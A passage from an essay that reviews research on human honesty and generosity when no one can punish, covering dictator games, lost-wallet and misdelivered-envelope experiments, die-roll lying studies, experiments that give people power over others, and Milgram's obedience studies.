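The combined criteria are a strength of the survey because they exclude many people who agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and those who were thinking only of a few murderous dictators. Similar questions also produced roughly comparable patterns. But 1,084 people divided evenly among six countries would be only about 180 in each, so chance could easily move a result of 12% by five points in either direction, and a result of 22% by six. The order of individual countries is therefore not very informative. The gap between the two groups of three countries is less likely to be due to chance, although grouping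 countries by their results makes any such gap look bigger.

The figures could also be wrong for reasons other than chance. A survey percentage applies to a whole country only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't, and a few careless respondents can noticeably inflate the figure for a rare opinion. Words such as "evil" may also be stronger in one language than in another. Some believers may have answered as they thought their religion required, but religion can't fully explain the results, because China is much less religious than Pakistan and had a higher rate.

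Even if careless answers accounted for half of the lowest figure, about one person in eighteen would be left. These people might be good neighbours, since nobody can build a hell and their wish doesn't affect how they treat anyone at work. The wish would matter only if one of them, or a movement that shared it, gained enormous power. Althaus and his co-authors fear that advanced AI could make it possible to carry out. Some might change their minds after thinking longer. The survey is still the clearest sign that ordinary good behaviour can coexist with values that most people would find horrifying if anyone acted on them.

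### Misjudging one another

People are not very good at estimating each other's values. Hanel and colleagues mention a Canadian survey in which three quarters of people in Ontario felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own, although research finds only modest differences in values between countries.

People also tend to think that others are becoming less moral. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected 177 survey questions put to Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether morality was changing. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said it had declined. Polls in dozens of other countries produced similar results. They also examined questions about the present, such as whether other people had treated the respondent with respect the day before. If morality had declined, these answers should have become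 more negative over the decades, but they barely changed. The year of the survey explained well under 1% of the variance.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people perceive moral decline because they hear mostly bad news about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and because their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, which makes the past look better. If so, people should see less decline among those they know personally and in the years before they were born. Further surveys supported both predictions.

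Flat ratings don't prove that behaviour stayed the same. If people's standards rose as behaviour improved, or fell as it got worse, they might give the same answers throughout. Even if morality did stay the same, it could have been low all along. The study mainly undermines one common argument for pessimism, that everybody can see how bad other people have become.

Such mistakes can be dangerous in themselves. If people in Hobbes's lawless world believe that others are worse than they are, they will arm themselves against neighbours who meant no harm, and those neighbours may then feel threatened.

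### What people say and what they do

In any of these surveys, people could claim values they don't act on. Schwartz and Bardi reply that ratings on their questionnaire predict how people vote, whether they cooperate in games, which careers they choose and whether they break the law, citing evidence from 19 countries and territories. In Finland and Israel, people who like to present themselves in a good light did not give the values higher ratings than others did.

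This is good evidence that the answers are meaningful, but it mostly concerns differences between people, while the sceptic is asking how much people care about others overall. If everyone exaggerated their concern for others by two points, the differences between their scores would stay the same. The scores would predict behaviour just as well, even though everyone would be less kind than they claimed.

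The link between values and behaviour is also weakest for benevolence, the value that people rate highest. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz compared people's ratings of values with how often they did things that express each one, as reported by themselves or by partners and peers. Tradition and stimulation were strongly related to the matching behaviour, power and universalism moderately, and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social pressure weakens the link, because when everyone expects a person to help a colleague, many people who don't care about helping do it too.

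People also don't have to give anything up when they rate their values. A man can sincerely rate honesty at 6 and wealth at 2 and still keep a million pounds that appears in his account by mistake, because he had no money at stake when he filled in the questionnaire. He may not know what he would do, since most people have never had a safe chance to take that much. The cashier, too, might sincerely call herself honest without knowing what she would do with an uncounted till.

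## Experiments on generosity and honesty when no one can punish

Economists can come close to testing how people behave when no one can punish them, as long as little money is involved. Since the 1980s they have handed people cash that they could safely keep, or asked them questions that they could safely lie about, and recorded what they did.

### Sharing with a stranger

In the *dictator game*, an experimenter gives one player some money, perhaps $10, and lets her decide how much to pass to a second player, who has to accept her decision. The players stay anonymous and never deal with each other again, so the second player can't punish her for being stingy, and she can't gain a reputation for generosity. A purely selfish player would keep all the money.

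In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another player, who has to accept the decision. Most players give something. Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments in 2011 and found that players gave away 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, and about 17% split it equally.

The "dictator" in this game has very little power. She can choose how generous to be but can't take anything the other player already has, so the 28% may not show how much people care about strangers. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some dictators take money. He recruited students at the University of Maryland and gave everyone $5, plus another $5 for the dictators. Some dictators could only give. Others could also take $1, or as much as $5, from a player in another room. In a final version, both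 players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average result for the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | Gained $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | Gained $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Lost $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both had earned their money | 47 | 6% | Lost $1.00 |

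The share of givers fell by half when players could also take $1 from the stranger. Yet a student who gives away $1 because she would rather the stranger had it should still give it, since she still has that option. List tentatively suggests that players infer from the options what the experimenter expects of them. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the meanest option available, but a player who could have taken the stranger's money can give him nothing and still feel fairly decent.

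Nicholas Bardsley had already found much the same when players could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel's pooled analysis suggested that the option to take made no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed the data in 2014 and found a substantial effect. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that they objected to how Engel coded these experiments.

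List's players were less willing to take money that the other player had earned, though. When the money was a windfall, half of them took $4.50 or more. When both players had worked for their pay, 66% neither gave nor took anything, and only 13 of the 47 took money, although nobody could have punished them. They seem to have thought that they didn't have to give the stranger anything, but that they had no right to take what he had earned.

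### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid a moral choice by not finding out that they face one. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) first had players choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the even split.

In another version, players saw only their own payoffs. Chance had decided whether the $6 option would leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and players could click a button to find out for free. More than four in ten didn't click. Among players whose $6 option would leave the stranger with $1, fewer than four in ten chose the even split. There were only a few dozen players, so the exact shares are uncertain. But Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, found the same pattern in a double-blind experiment, where even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what.

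A player who cared about the stranger had a good reason to click, because she might be able to give him $4 more by giving up $1. A player who cared only about money would have taken the $6 in both versions, so the change must come from people who are fair when they know the consequences but would rather not know them. This trait is worrying in someone with authority, since a minister who never visits the prisons he runs can remain ignorant of much that happens in them without trying.

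### Casino chips and misdelivered envelopes

Players in a dictator game also know that a researcher will study their choices. Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner used randomization to hide each person's decision from both the recipient and the experimenter, and giving almost disappeared. Being watched, even by someone who will do nothing about it, affects people in many other settings, discussed later under accountability.

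Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran the dictator game on people who didn't know they were playing. An actor approached someone waiting alone at a bus stop in Las Vegas, said he was late for the airport and had no time to cash his casino chips, and handed over $20 worth. A second actor stood nearby, busy with a phone call. The first actor also told some people that they could split the chips with that man however they wanted. None of the 60 people gave him any, the psychologist Robert Kurzban reports in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*. Winking and Mizer also invited people to play the game knowingly with casino chips, and most of them shared, according to a blog summary, *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016).

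None of the 60 people gave, so the true share of givers at such bus stops is probably below about 5%. But the situation differs from the laboratory in other ways besides secrecy. A commenter in a LessWrong thread, *Are all dictator game results artifacts?*, suggested that people may dislike starting conversations with strangers. The man on the phone also had no better claim to the chips than anyone else in the street. Kurzban himself thought it hasty to conclude much from one study in one city.

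A Dutch experiment had a very different result. Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, put transparent envelopes through 40 letterboxes in Tilburg, as if misdelivered. Each held two €5 notes and a card thanking a volunteer, whose name and address were on the front. The residents did not know that anyone was studying them, and they had to walk to a postbox or to the volunteer's house to return the money. Twenty of the 40 returned it.

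Stoop also gave such envelopes to people who knew they were in a study, but told them truthfully that nobody could trace their decision. The money came back from 23 of 40 students and 17 of 40 ordinary citizens who received it in a laboratory, and from 16 of 40 citizens who read the instructions at home. He concluded that knowing about the study made no difference. But with groups this small, chance alone could easily change the difference between two of them by 20 percentage points, so the study can only rule out a large effect.

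People in Las Vegas were probably no less kind to strangers than people in Tilburg. The chips belonged to the person at the bus stop, who could only have given them away as a gift, while the cash in the envelope belonged to a volunteer with a name and an address. Stoop mentions this difference and adds that his subjects could see exactly how much the volunteer stood to lose. The results fit well with those of List, whose players stopped giving once they had other options but mostly did not take earned money.

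Even if the laboratory exaggerates how generous people are, giving there may still partly show which people are more considerate than others. In *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*, Franzen and Pointner sent misaddressed letters containing money to people who had played the game some time earlier. Those who had given more in the game were more likely to return the letter.

### When failing to return money isn't theft

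Some people leave other people's post on a shelf and forget about it, so we can't assume that the other half of Tilburg's residents were thieves. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) estimated how often this kind of forgetting happens. They misdelivered envelopes to 180 rich and 180 poor Dutch households. Each envelope contained a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a transfer card that only the grandson could cash. The contents were visible through the paper.

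| Household | Returned the useless card | Returned the cash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 86% | 77% | 9 points |
| Poor | 48% | 28% | 20 points |

Fewer than half of the poor households returned a card that was worthless to them, so greed alone can't explain most of their failures to return cash. The last column is a better rough measure of how much the money tempted people. The difference for rich households was small enough to be due to chance.

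The rich were more honest by any of these measures, but they were also under less financial pressure. Their average wealth was about €2.5 million, compared with €27,000 for the poor households, who sent back fewer envelopes the longer it had been since payday. After allowing for this pressure, Andreoni and colleagues still found a gap of about 31 percentage points in how often the two groups returned the transfer card. They could not tell whether the gap came from education, wealth or something else.

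### Six hundred private dice

Economists can also measure lying in a group without identifying who lied. They ask people to roll a die in private and pay them according to the number they report. A person who reports a six may have rolled one, but if a large group reports sixes far more often than one time in six, some of them almost certainly lied.

Suppose 600 people each roll a die once and receive $1 for every dot they report. If everyone is honest, about 100 people should report each number, and the average payment should be about $3.50. If everyone claims a six, the average is $6. The table shows two invented groups that both average $4.

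| Number reported | Everyone honest | A few people lie a lot | Many people lie a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 200 | 160 |
| Average payment | $3.50 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

In the first dishonest group, a fifth of the people, or 120, claim a six whatever they roll. About 20 of them really roll a six, and the other 100 lie, which raises the number of reported sixes from about 100 to about 200. An honest group would almost never report that many, since chance usually moves the count by only about nine. But half of the people who claim a six are telling the truth, and the experimenter can't tell which half. In the other dishonest group, 60% of those who roll below six add a single dot, so 300 people lie. The average payment is about the same in both dishonest groups, but the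 full pattern of reports can distinguish them.

In both groups, people collect $0.50 of the $2.50 they could have gained on average by lying, forgoing 80% of the possible gain. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, calculated this percentage for real experiments by combining 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. People forwent about three quarters of the possible gain, which would mean an average payment of about $4.13 with the dice above.

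This is strong evidence against Glaucon's view that everyone would cheat if it were safe. It is weaker evidence of kindness, because usually only the researcher loses money when people lie. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond ran further experiments to find out why people hold back. The explanation that fitted best was that people want both to be honest and to *look* honest. A person who really rolls a six may worry that the experimenter will think she made it up. People can therefore still care what others think when no one can punish them, and some of what looks like private conscience may depend on imagining how others would judge them.

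### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test of honesty outside the laboratory. Research assistants took more than 17,000 wallets to banks, hotels, theatres, post offices and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, an assistant handed a wallet to an employee at the front desk, said they had found it in the street and were in a hurry, and asked the employee to take care of it. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a grocery list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13 in local money.

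Employees wrote to the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries and did not significantly lower it in the other two. Reporting rates varied much more across countries than the effect of money did. Taipei Times (2019) lists Switzerland and Norway as having the highest rates and Peru, Morocco and China as having the lowest.

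In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94, and employees reported 72% of them. The 51% rate for the smaller sum covers all 40 countries, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Within the three countries, the larger sum raised the rate by only about ten percentage points over the smaller one, according to The Economist.

Few people predicted this result. Ordinary Americans who were told about the experiment expected employees to return about 73% of the empty wallets but only 55% of the fullest ones. A panel of 279 leading economists was somewhat more accurate, expecting the amount of money to make little difference.

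An employee could have emailed the owner and kept the cash, but when the researchers collected some of the reported wallets, they found nearly all the money still inside. They also checked whether security cameras or witnesses had affected the results, and according to Scientific American, neither did. But the employees were at work, and a stranger who could come back knew exactly where the wallet was. The employees were therefore still somewhat accountable, though less than they would be under a nightly count. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, raises a different objection, that a person who hands in a wallet full of money sets an example of honesty. The experiment did not test what people do when they find a wallet themselves on an empty street.

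The sharpest dispute is over China, where Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and also checked whether employees still had the wallets. Much as before, few employees had sent an email, but far more had kept the wallet safe. Keeping a wallet safe until its owner comes back is also honest. Yang and colleagues argued that people in collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual, are more likely to do this than to contact the owner. Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, three of the original researchers, replied that this link between culture and safekeeping came from a statistical error and disappeared when they corrected it. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe* records the replication as mixed.

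Even without the theory about collectivism, email is a questionable measure of honesty. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese participants would be much more likely to put a WeChat contact than an email address on their belongings. Ranking countries by email responses therefore partly measures how people use email. This criticism applies much less to the effect of money. Within each country, wallets with and without money had the same kind of address inside, so a dislike of email would lower both rates.

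### Do people expect too little of one another?

The *World Happiness Report 2025* compared these results with surveys on whether people expected to get back a lost wallet. People returned wallets about twice as often as respondents expected. The report treats this as evidence that people underestimate one another's kindness, and argues that they would be happier if they knew the truth.

The Americans who predicted the results of the wallet experiment were too pessimistic about wallets with a lot of money but far too optimistic about empty ones, fewer than half of which came back. The two surveys may have produced different results because their questions were about different people. A person who imagines losing her own wallet thinks of a stranger in the street finding it, while the experiment tested receptionists and bank clerks. Nobody has measured how often strangers in the street return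 wallets in all these countries, so the claim that people expect half as much honesty as they would get is weaker than it sounds. People do seem to overestimate how much money tempts others, which fits with the false belief in moral decline that Mastroianni and Gilbert documented.

### Concern for others or for one's own image

An employee who returns a stranger's wallet may care about the owner, or she may care mostly about seeing herself as honest. Cohn and his co-authors believe both motives are at work. In a University of Zurich press release, Cohn said that people value an honest self-image more than a short-term gain.

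The effect of money can't separate the motives, because the owner of a full wallet has lost more and so has a greater need for help, but keeping a full wallet also feels more like stealing, as people confirmed when the researchers asked them. In the three countries with the $94 wallets, the researchers also left the key out of some wallets that contained money. Keeping the cash is theft with or without a key, and a stranger's key is useless to the finder. Employees still reported wallets with a key about nine percentage points more often, so at least some of them must have been thinking about the owner.

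The dictator games point the other way. Players in List's experiment could still give as much as before, and players in the experiment with hidden payoffs could learn the consequences with a single click. Yet many people stopped being generous when they could do so without looking bad to themselves or others, which is hard to explain if they wanted the stranger to have the money.

Both motives count as disposition, since they can keep a person honest where nobody else can see. But power may affect them very differently. Concern for others depends on how much harm an act does, while concern for one's self-image depends on what one calls the act, and powerful people have plenty of help finding an acceptable name for what they do. An official who would be ashamed to take $94 from a wallet may accept a far larger "consulting fee" from a company he regulates. The owner of the island's only boat,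 who had come to believe that he deserved most of the fish, could take them and still think well of himself.

The experiments also fit poorly with Hume's view that people with power over the weak would ignore their property rights but still be kind to them when kindness required little sacrifice. In List's experiment and in the two cities, people left other people's money alone more reliably than they made gifts. Hume could reply that these people grew up among equals who punish theft, and kept the habit of not stealing even when nobody would punish them. Experiments that give people more power over others, and for longer, are a better test of whether such habits last.

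### What a few dollars can't show

The sums in these experiments were small. List's dictators could gain at most $5 by taking, and the fullest wallets held $94. People who would do almost anything for a fortune may still pass up sums this small to avoid feeling bad.

Some evidence suggests that stakes affect generosity. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025), people who played for imaginary money clustered more closely around the even split than people who played for a real £1, and the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with £5. In an earlier study involving Brañas-Garza, *Hyper altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, very generous gifts disappeared when people played for a lot of money, although sharing remained common. Results from the poor Dutch households, for whom €20 means more at the end of the month, suggest that stakes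 affect honesty too. But in the combined die-roll studies, people lied about as often for several dollars as for a few cents. In the wallet experiment, people returned the $94 wallets more often than the $13 ones.

These experiments did not test how people behave when the stakes are a thousand or a million times higher. A clerk whose conscience would make her turn down $500 but not $5,000 would return every wallet in the experiment, report her die honestly and post the envelope back to the volunteer. The researchers could not distinguish her from someone who would refuse any amount. Carlsmith's employee, who has a chance at $10 million, would probably have passed all of these tests too.

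## Experiments that give people power over others

None of the people in those experiments was in charge of anyone else. Researchers have to assign power at random to separate the two parts of Acton's claim. If the people who get power then behave worse than the people who don't, the power must be the cause.

That still doesn't explain how power had this effect. Suppose the manager puts the cashier in charge of the shop and stops counting the till, and a year later money is missing. The cashier may have wanted to steal all along, and power only revealed it. Or a year as the boss may have changed her, and she now thinks of the till as hers. A good enough test of character could pick out safe rulers beforehand if power only reveals people, but if power changes them, someone could honestly pass the test and still become dangerous.

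### Two theories of what power does

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked business students to supervise four workers in another building. Some students could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while others could only try to persuade them. Kipnis had made up the workers and their output, so every student saw the same performance. The students with more power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and were less keen to meet them. *From power to action* (Galinsky, 2003) assumes that power has "metamorphic effects" on people who experience it.

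The best-known account of why this might happen is the *approach-inhibition theory*, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. As Guinote and Chen describe it in *Power as Active Self* (2018), people have one motivational system that responds to rewards, such as food and sex, and makes them cheerful and eager to act, and another that responds to threats and makes them anxious and careful. Power brings more rewards and fewer threats, so the reward system takes over. A powerful person therefore feels good, expects things to turn out well, judges other people quickly and does what she feels like doing. Someone without power faces more threats, so she is more anxious and watches what she says.

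Guinote and Chen cite research in which powerful people talked for longer, interrupted more, and overestimated how much others liked them and agreed with them. In another study they describe, hotel managers spent less time than their staff reading about the personal qualities of fictional job applicants.

On the rival view, power frees people to pursue whatever goals they already have, which may include helping others. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, compared people who attend to what others need with people who expect favours to be repaid. They reminded both groups of power without mentioning it, for example by seating them in a professor's chair rather than the visitor's chair. The reminder made the first group act more responsibly and the second more selfishly.

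DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found something similar for *moral identity*, which is how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of who they are. They surveyed working adults and ran an experiment in which participants wrote about either an ordinary day or having power. Each participant could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance of winning a lottery, but if people took too many, nobody could win. Participants who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about having power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and people with a strong one took about 5.5.

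Guinote and Chen extend this view to goals that come from the situation. They think power magnifies whichever goals are foremost in a person's mind, so a charitable woman might become either kinder or more ruthless after a promotion in a cut-throat company. That makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because some goal the person may have had in mind could explain almost any behaviour.

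The two theories still make different predictions that researchers can test. Suppose that before they have power, Ann takes one of every five opportunities to be selfish and Ben takes three. If power pushes everyone the same way, Ann might go up to two and Ben to four. If power lets people act on goals they already had, Ann might drop to none while Ben goes up to five. To test this, researchers have to measure people's honesty first and then give some of them real power.

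### Leaders who set their own pay

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which business students in Switzerland played a version of the dictator game where the dictator leads a group. Bendahan and colleagues varied how many choices a leader had and how many people were under her, because Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, had treated power as a combination of discretion and the means to impose one's will on others.

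In their first experiment, the researchers picked 162 leaders at random from 478 students. Each leader had one or three followers, who sat in the same room but did not know who their leader was. The leader made one decision about everyone's pay. All leaders could choose any of the first three options below, and some could also choose the fourth. The researchers did not label any option as selfish. A hundred points were worth $5.60.

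| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Or each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 130 |

Compared with the default, a selfish option took 6 points in total from the followers for every 5 it gave the leader. So leaders who chose one increased their own share and reduced the group's total earnings.

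In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the design at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table compares the share of leaders who chose a selfish or very selfish option. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
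| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The fourth option made leaders more selfish in both experiments. Having more followers made a large difference in Switzerland but a negligible one in the repeat.

If leaders in the Swiss experiment cared about their followers' total pay, it is odd that they helped less when they had more followers. By giving up 10 points to choose the equal option, a leader could give three followers 60 points between them, but a single follower only 20. Leaders may have been looking at the harm to each person, since a single follower lost 60 points under the selfish option, while three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues point out that rulers who raid the treasury are in the same position. A president who steals $1 billion from 50 million citizens takes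 $20 from each.

The fourth option gave leaders more power, but it also gave them a bigger temptation. Suppose choosing either selfish option would feel as bad to a leader as losing 100 points. She would turn down an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150, even though her conscience was the same in both cases. Carlsmith's employee similarly changed her mind when she became certain that she would get away with the theft.

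This can't be the whole explanation, because in the repeat, 29% of the leaders with four options chose the merely selfish one when they could have taken more. The very selfish option may have made it look moderate, much as List's players felt decent about giving nothing once they could take. Giurge and colleagues doubt this, since nearly as many leaders, 25%, had chosen the selfish option when it was the worst one available. But the shares could be similar because some leaders who would have settled for 50 extra points moved up to 150 and others took their place.

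The repeat's result is also a little fragile. Giurge and colleagues had excluded 14 leaders from very small sessions, where they might have been able to guess who their followers were. When the researchers included these leaders, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people are less willing to take money from someone they can identify. If so, the effect depends on anonymity as well as power, and a ruler personally knows almost none of the people he rules.

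### Honest leaders, before and after

In the second Swiss experiment, Bendahan and colleagues gave students a personality test that included a measure of honesty and took saliva samples. Several weeks later, in the laboratory, they asked everyone which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81% said the default, 16% the equal split and 3% the selfish option. The researchers announced these results to everyone and then appointed the leaders.

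The 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. All of them started with one follower and three options, and for 96 leaders this never changed. The other 72, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second stage and a very selfish option in the third. I calculated the averages below from the published means and correlations, so they are approximate.

| Selfish decisions out of five | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
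|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders whose power grew | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Leaders whose power stayed the same | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The leaders whose power grew were already somewhat more selfish in the first stage, when everyone had the same power. This must be due to chance in the random assignment, and it exaggerates some of the results. Among leaders who had said that the selfish option was wrong, 47% of those with constant power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with growing power, but part of that gap was there from the start. The rise from 1.9 to 3.0 is a fairer measure, and it amounts to about one more selfish decision in every five. Most of the increase came with the fourth option, which offered an extra $3 per decision instead of $1.

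Leaders who scored higher on honesty in the personality test made fewer selfish decisions at first, and the correlation was still there in the last stage, though somewhat weaker (−0.22, compared with −0.30). But growing power increased selfish decisions by about as much among honest leaders as among everyone else. This counts against the view that power only reveals what people are already like, though not very strongly, because 168 leaders are too few to rule out a moderate difference in how honest and dishonest people respond to power.

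Bendahan and colleagues conclude that even honest leaders "rather easily changed their moral perspectives". I think this goes beyond their evidence. They measured what leaders did, not what leaders thought was right, and a leader can take the money while still believing that she shouldn't. Power made leaders more selfish on average, but those who were more selfish than others in the first stage tended to remain so in the last (the correlation between their choices in the two stages was 0.79).

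Bendahan and colleagues used the saliva samples to measure testosterone, a hormone that researchers have linked to dominance. Power increased selfish decisions more than twice as steeply in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. But the experiment did not randomize testosterone levels, and the men had more than five times as much testosterone as the women. The analysis adjusted for sex, but a single study testing this many possible explanations for corruption was likely to find at least one that seemed to matter.

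A later experiment offers some support for the idea that power corrupts. Mead (2018) proposed that it does so by making people feel entitled, especially if they have high testosterone. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers told 206 people that they had the best score on a leadership test, and told half of them that they would be the boss in a group task. Among people with high testosterone, those who expected to be the boss scored higher on the part of a narcissism questionnaire that concerns exploiting others. Expecting power changed how these people saw themselves before they had made any decisions as boss, which is closer to what Acton meant by corruption than taking three dollars is.

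### Remembering power instead of having it

These experiments are unusual because they give people real power. Researchers much more often ask some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others to write about a time when someone had power over them. This method is cheap and quick, and much of what psychologists have claimed about power is based on it.

The method makes it easy to guess what the researchers are looking for. A person who has just spent five minutes describing how she bossed someone around, and then gets a chance to be pushy, may act as she thinks the researchers expect. Giurge and colleagues avoided the method for this reason, as did Bendahan and colleagues. Studies that use it also often lack a neutral group, so if people who remember having power act more boldly than people who remember being powerless, it may be because feeling weak makes people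 timid.

A well-known 2006 study reported that people who remembered having power were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Many Labs 3, which repeated ten psychology experiments at 20 universities, failed to find the effect in 2016. This failure weakens one of the main explanations for why power would make people callous. It also weakens the rival theory, since DeCelles and colleagues also had participants remember having power, and Chen and colleagues only had theirs sit in a powerful person's chair.

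### Do rich people behave worse?

Wealth gives people some power over others, and researchers can study its effects without having to assign it. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported seven studies in which people of higher social class behaved worse. Drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians at junctions in California. Richer participants cheated more in a game of chance. In one study the researchers made participants feel rich by having them compare themselves with the very poorest people, and the participants then took more sweets from a jar meant for children.

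The psychologist Gregory Francis soon pointed out that all seven studies had found the effect, though they were so small that at least one should probably have missed it even if it was real. Studies that didn't find the effect may therefore have gone unpublished.

Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle tested the idea in 2015 with much larger samples, most of them representative of whole countries. Each of their studies of donations and volunteering covered about 4,000 to 37,000 people. People of higher class were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger share of their income, volunteered more and were more helpful. In an economic game with 1,421 players, they were also more trusting and more trustworthy. The researchers did not find the opposite pattern anywhere.

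This doesn't quite settle the matter, because someone can give generously to charity and still drive at pedestrians, and most of the large surveys relied on what people said about themselves. But the Dutch study tested actual behaviour, and rich households returned more misdelivered envelopes than poor ones even though they had a chance to steal. The claim that rich people are generally worse now has little support. Even if it were true, we would learn little about power from it, since bad behaviour might help people get rich.

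### Milgram's shock machine

The most famous experiment on power and cruelty is mostly about people following orders. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited men from around New Haven for what he called a study of memory. Each man played a teacher who had to punish a learner's mistakes with electric shocks of 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the first version, 26 of 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts, after the learner had banged on the wall and then gone silent.

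Milgram ran more than 20 versions, and the results varied enormously. The ones below had 40 men each.

| Version | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave his orders by telephone | About 21% |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 10% |
| Teacher chose the voltage himself | 2.5% |

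The last version is the most relevant to power. Those teachers could give a stranger any shock they liked, and no one told them to stop. Thirty-eight of the 40 never went past 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demanded to be let out, and most stayed well below it. They had nothing to gain from hurting him, so the experiment doesn't test greed. But it is good evidence against the idea that most people secretly enjoy cruelty and hide it only for fear of punishment, because the experiment gave any man who did an ideal excuse to hurt someone.

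When the experimenter was in the room, the teacher had power over the learner but had to answer to somebody else. Milgram's results are bad news about how subordinates behave. A ruler who wants to hurt people may not need many sadists, because a confident official can get ordinary men to do it, at least for an hour and for a scientific study. The version with two rebels offers some hope, because few men kept obeying after they saw others refuse.

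Modern ethics committees would not allow a full repeat of Milgram's experiment. In 2009 Jerry Burger reported a partial one that stopped at 150 volts, because most of the men who passed that point in Milgram's version went on to the end. In Burger's version, 28 of 40 people, or 70%, were ready to continue beyond 150 volts, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's. If the same proportion of those people had gone to the end as in Milgram's version, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts, but that is only a guess. Burger had screened out people who might find the experiment too upsetting, and he told everyone repeatedly that they could leave and keep their pay.

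Some of Milgram's subjects may have doubted that the shocks were real. In his follow-up survey, 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and another 24% had some doubts but thought they probably were. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues published an old analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, which they had found in the archives. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. Disbelief probably inflated the obedience rate, but subjects who went up to 450 volts also had a strong motive to say afterwards that they hadn't believed the shocks were real.

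In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King had students give real shocks to a puppy, which yelped in front of them, so the students had little reason to think that the victim was acting. Twenty of the 26 students went on to the highest level. The sample was very small, though, and people may treat a puppy differently from a person.

### Two mock prisons

In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo turned a basement at Stanford University into a prison and divided about two dozen young men at random into guards and prisoners. The guards woke the prisoners at night, made them do press-ups and humiliated them. Zimbardo had planned to run the study for two weeks but stopped it after six days. He concluded that the role of guard had made ordinary young men cruel.

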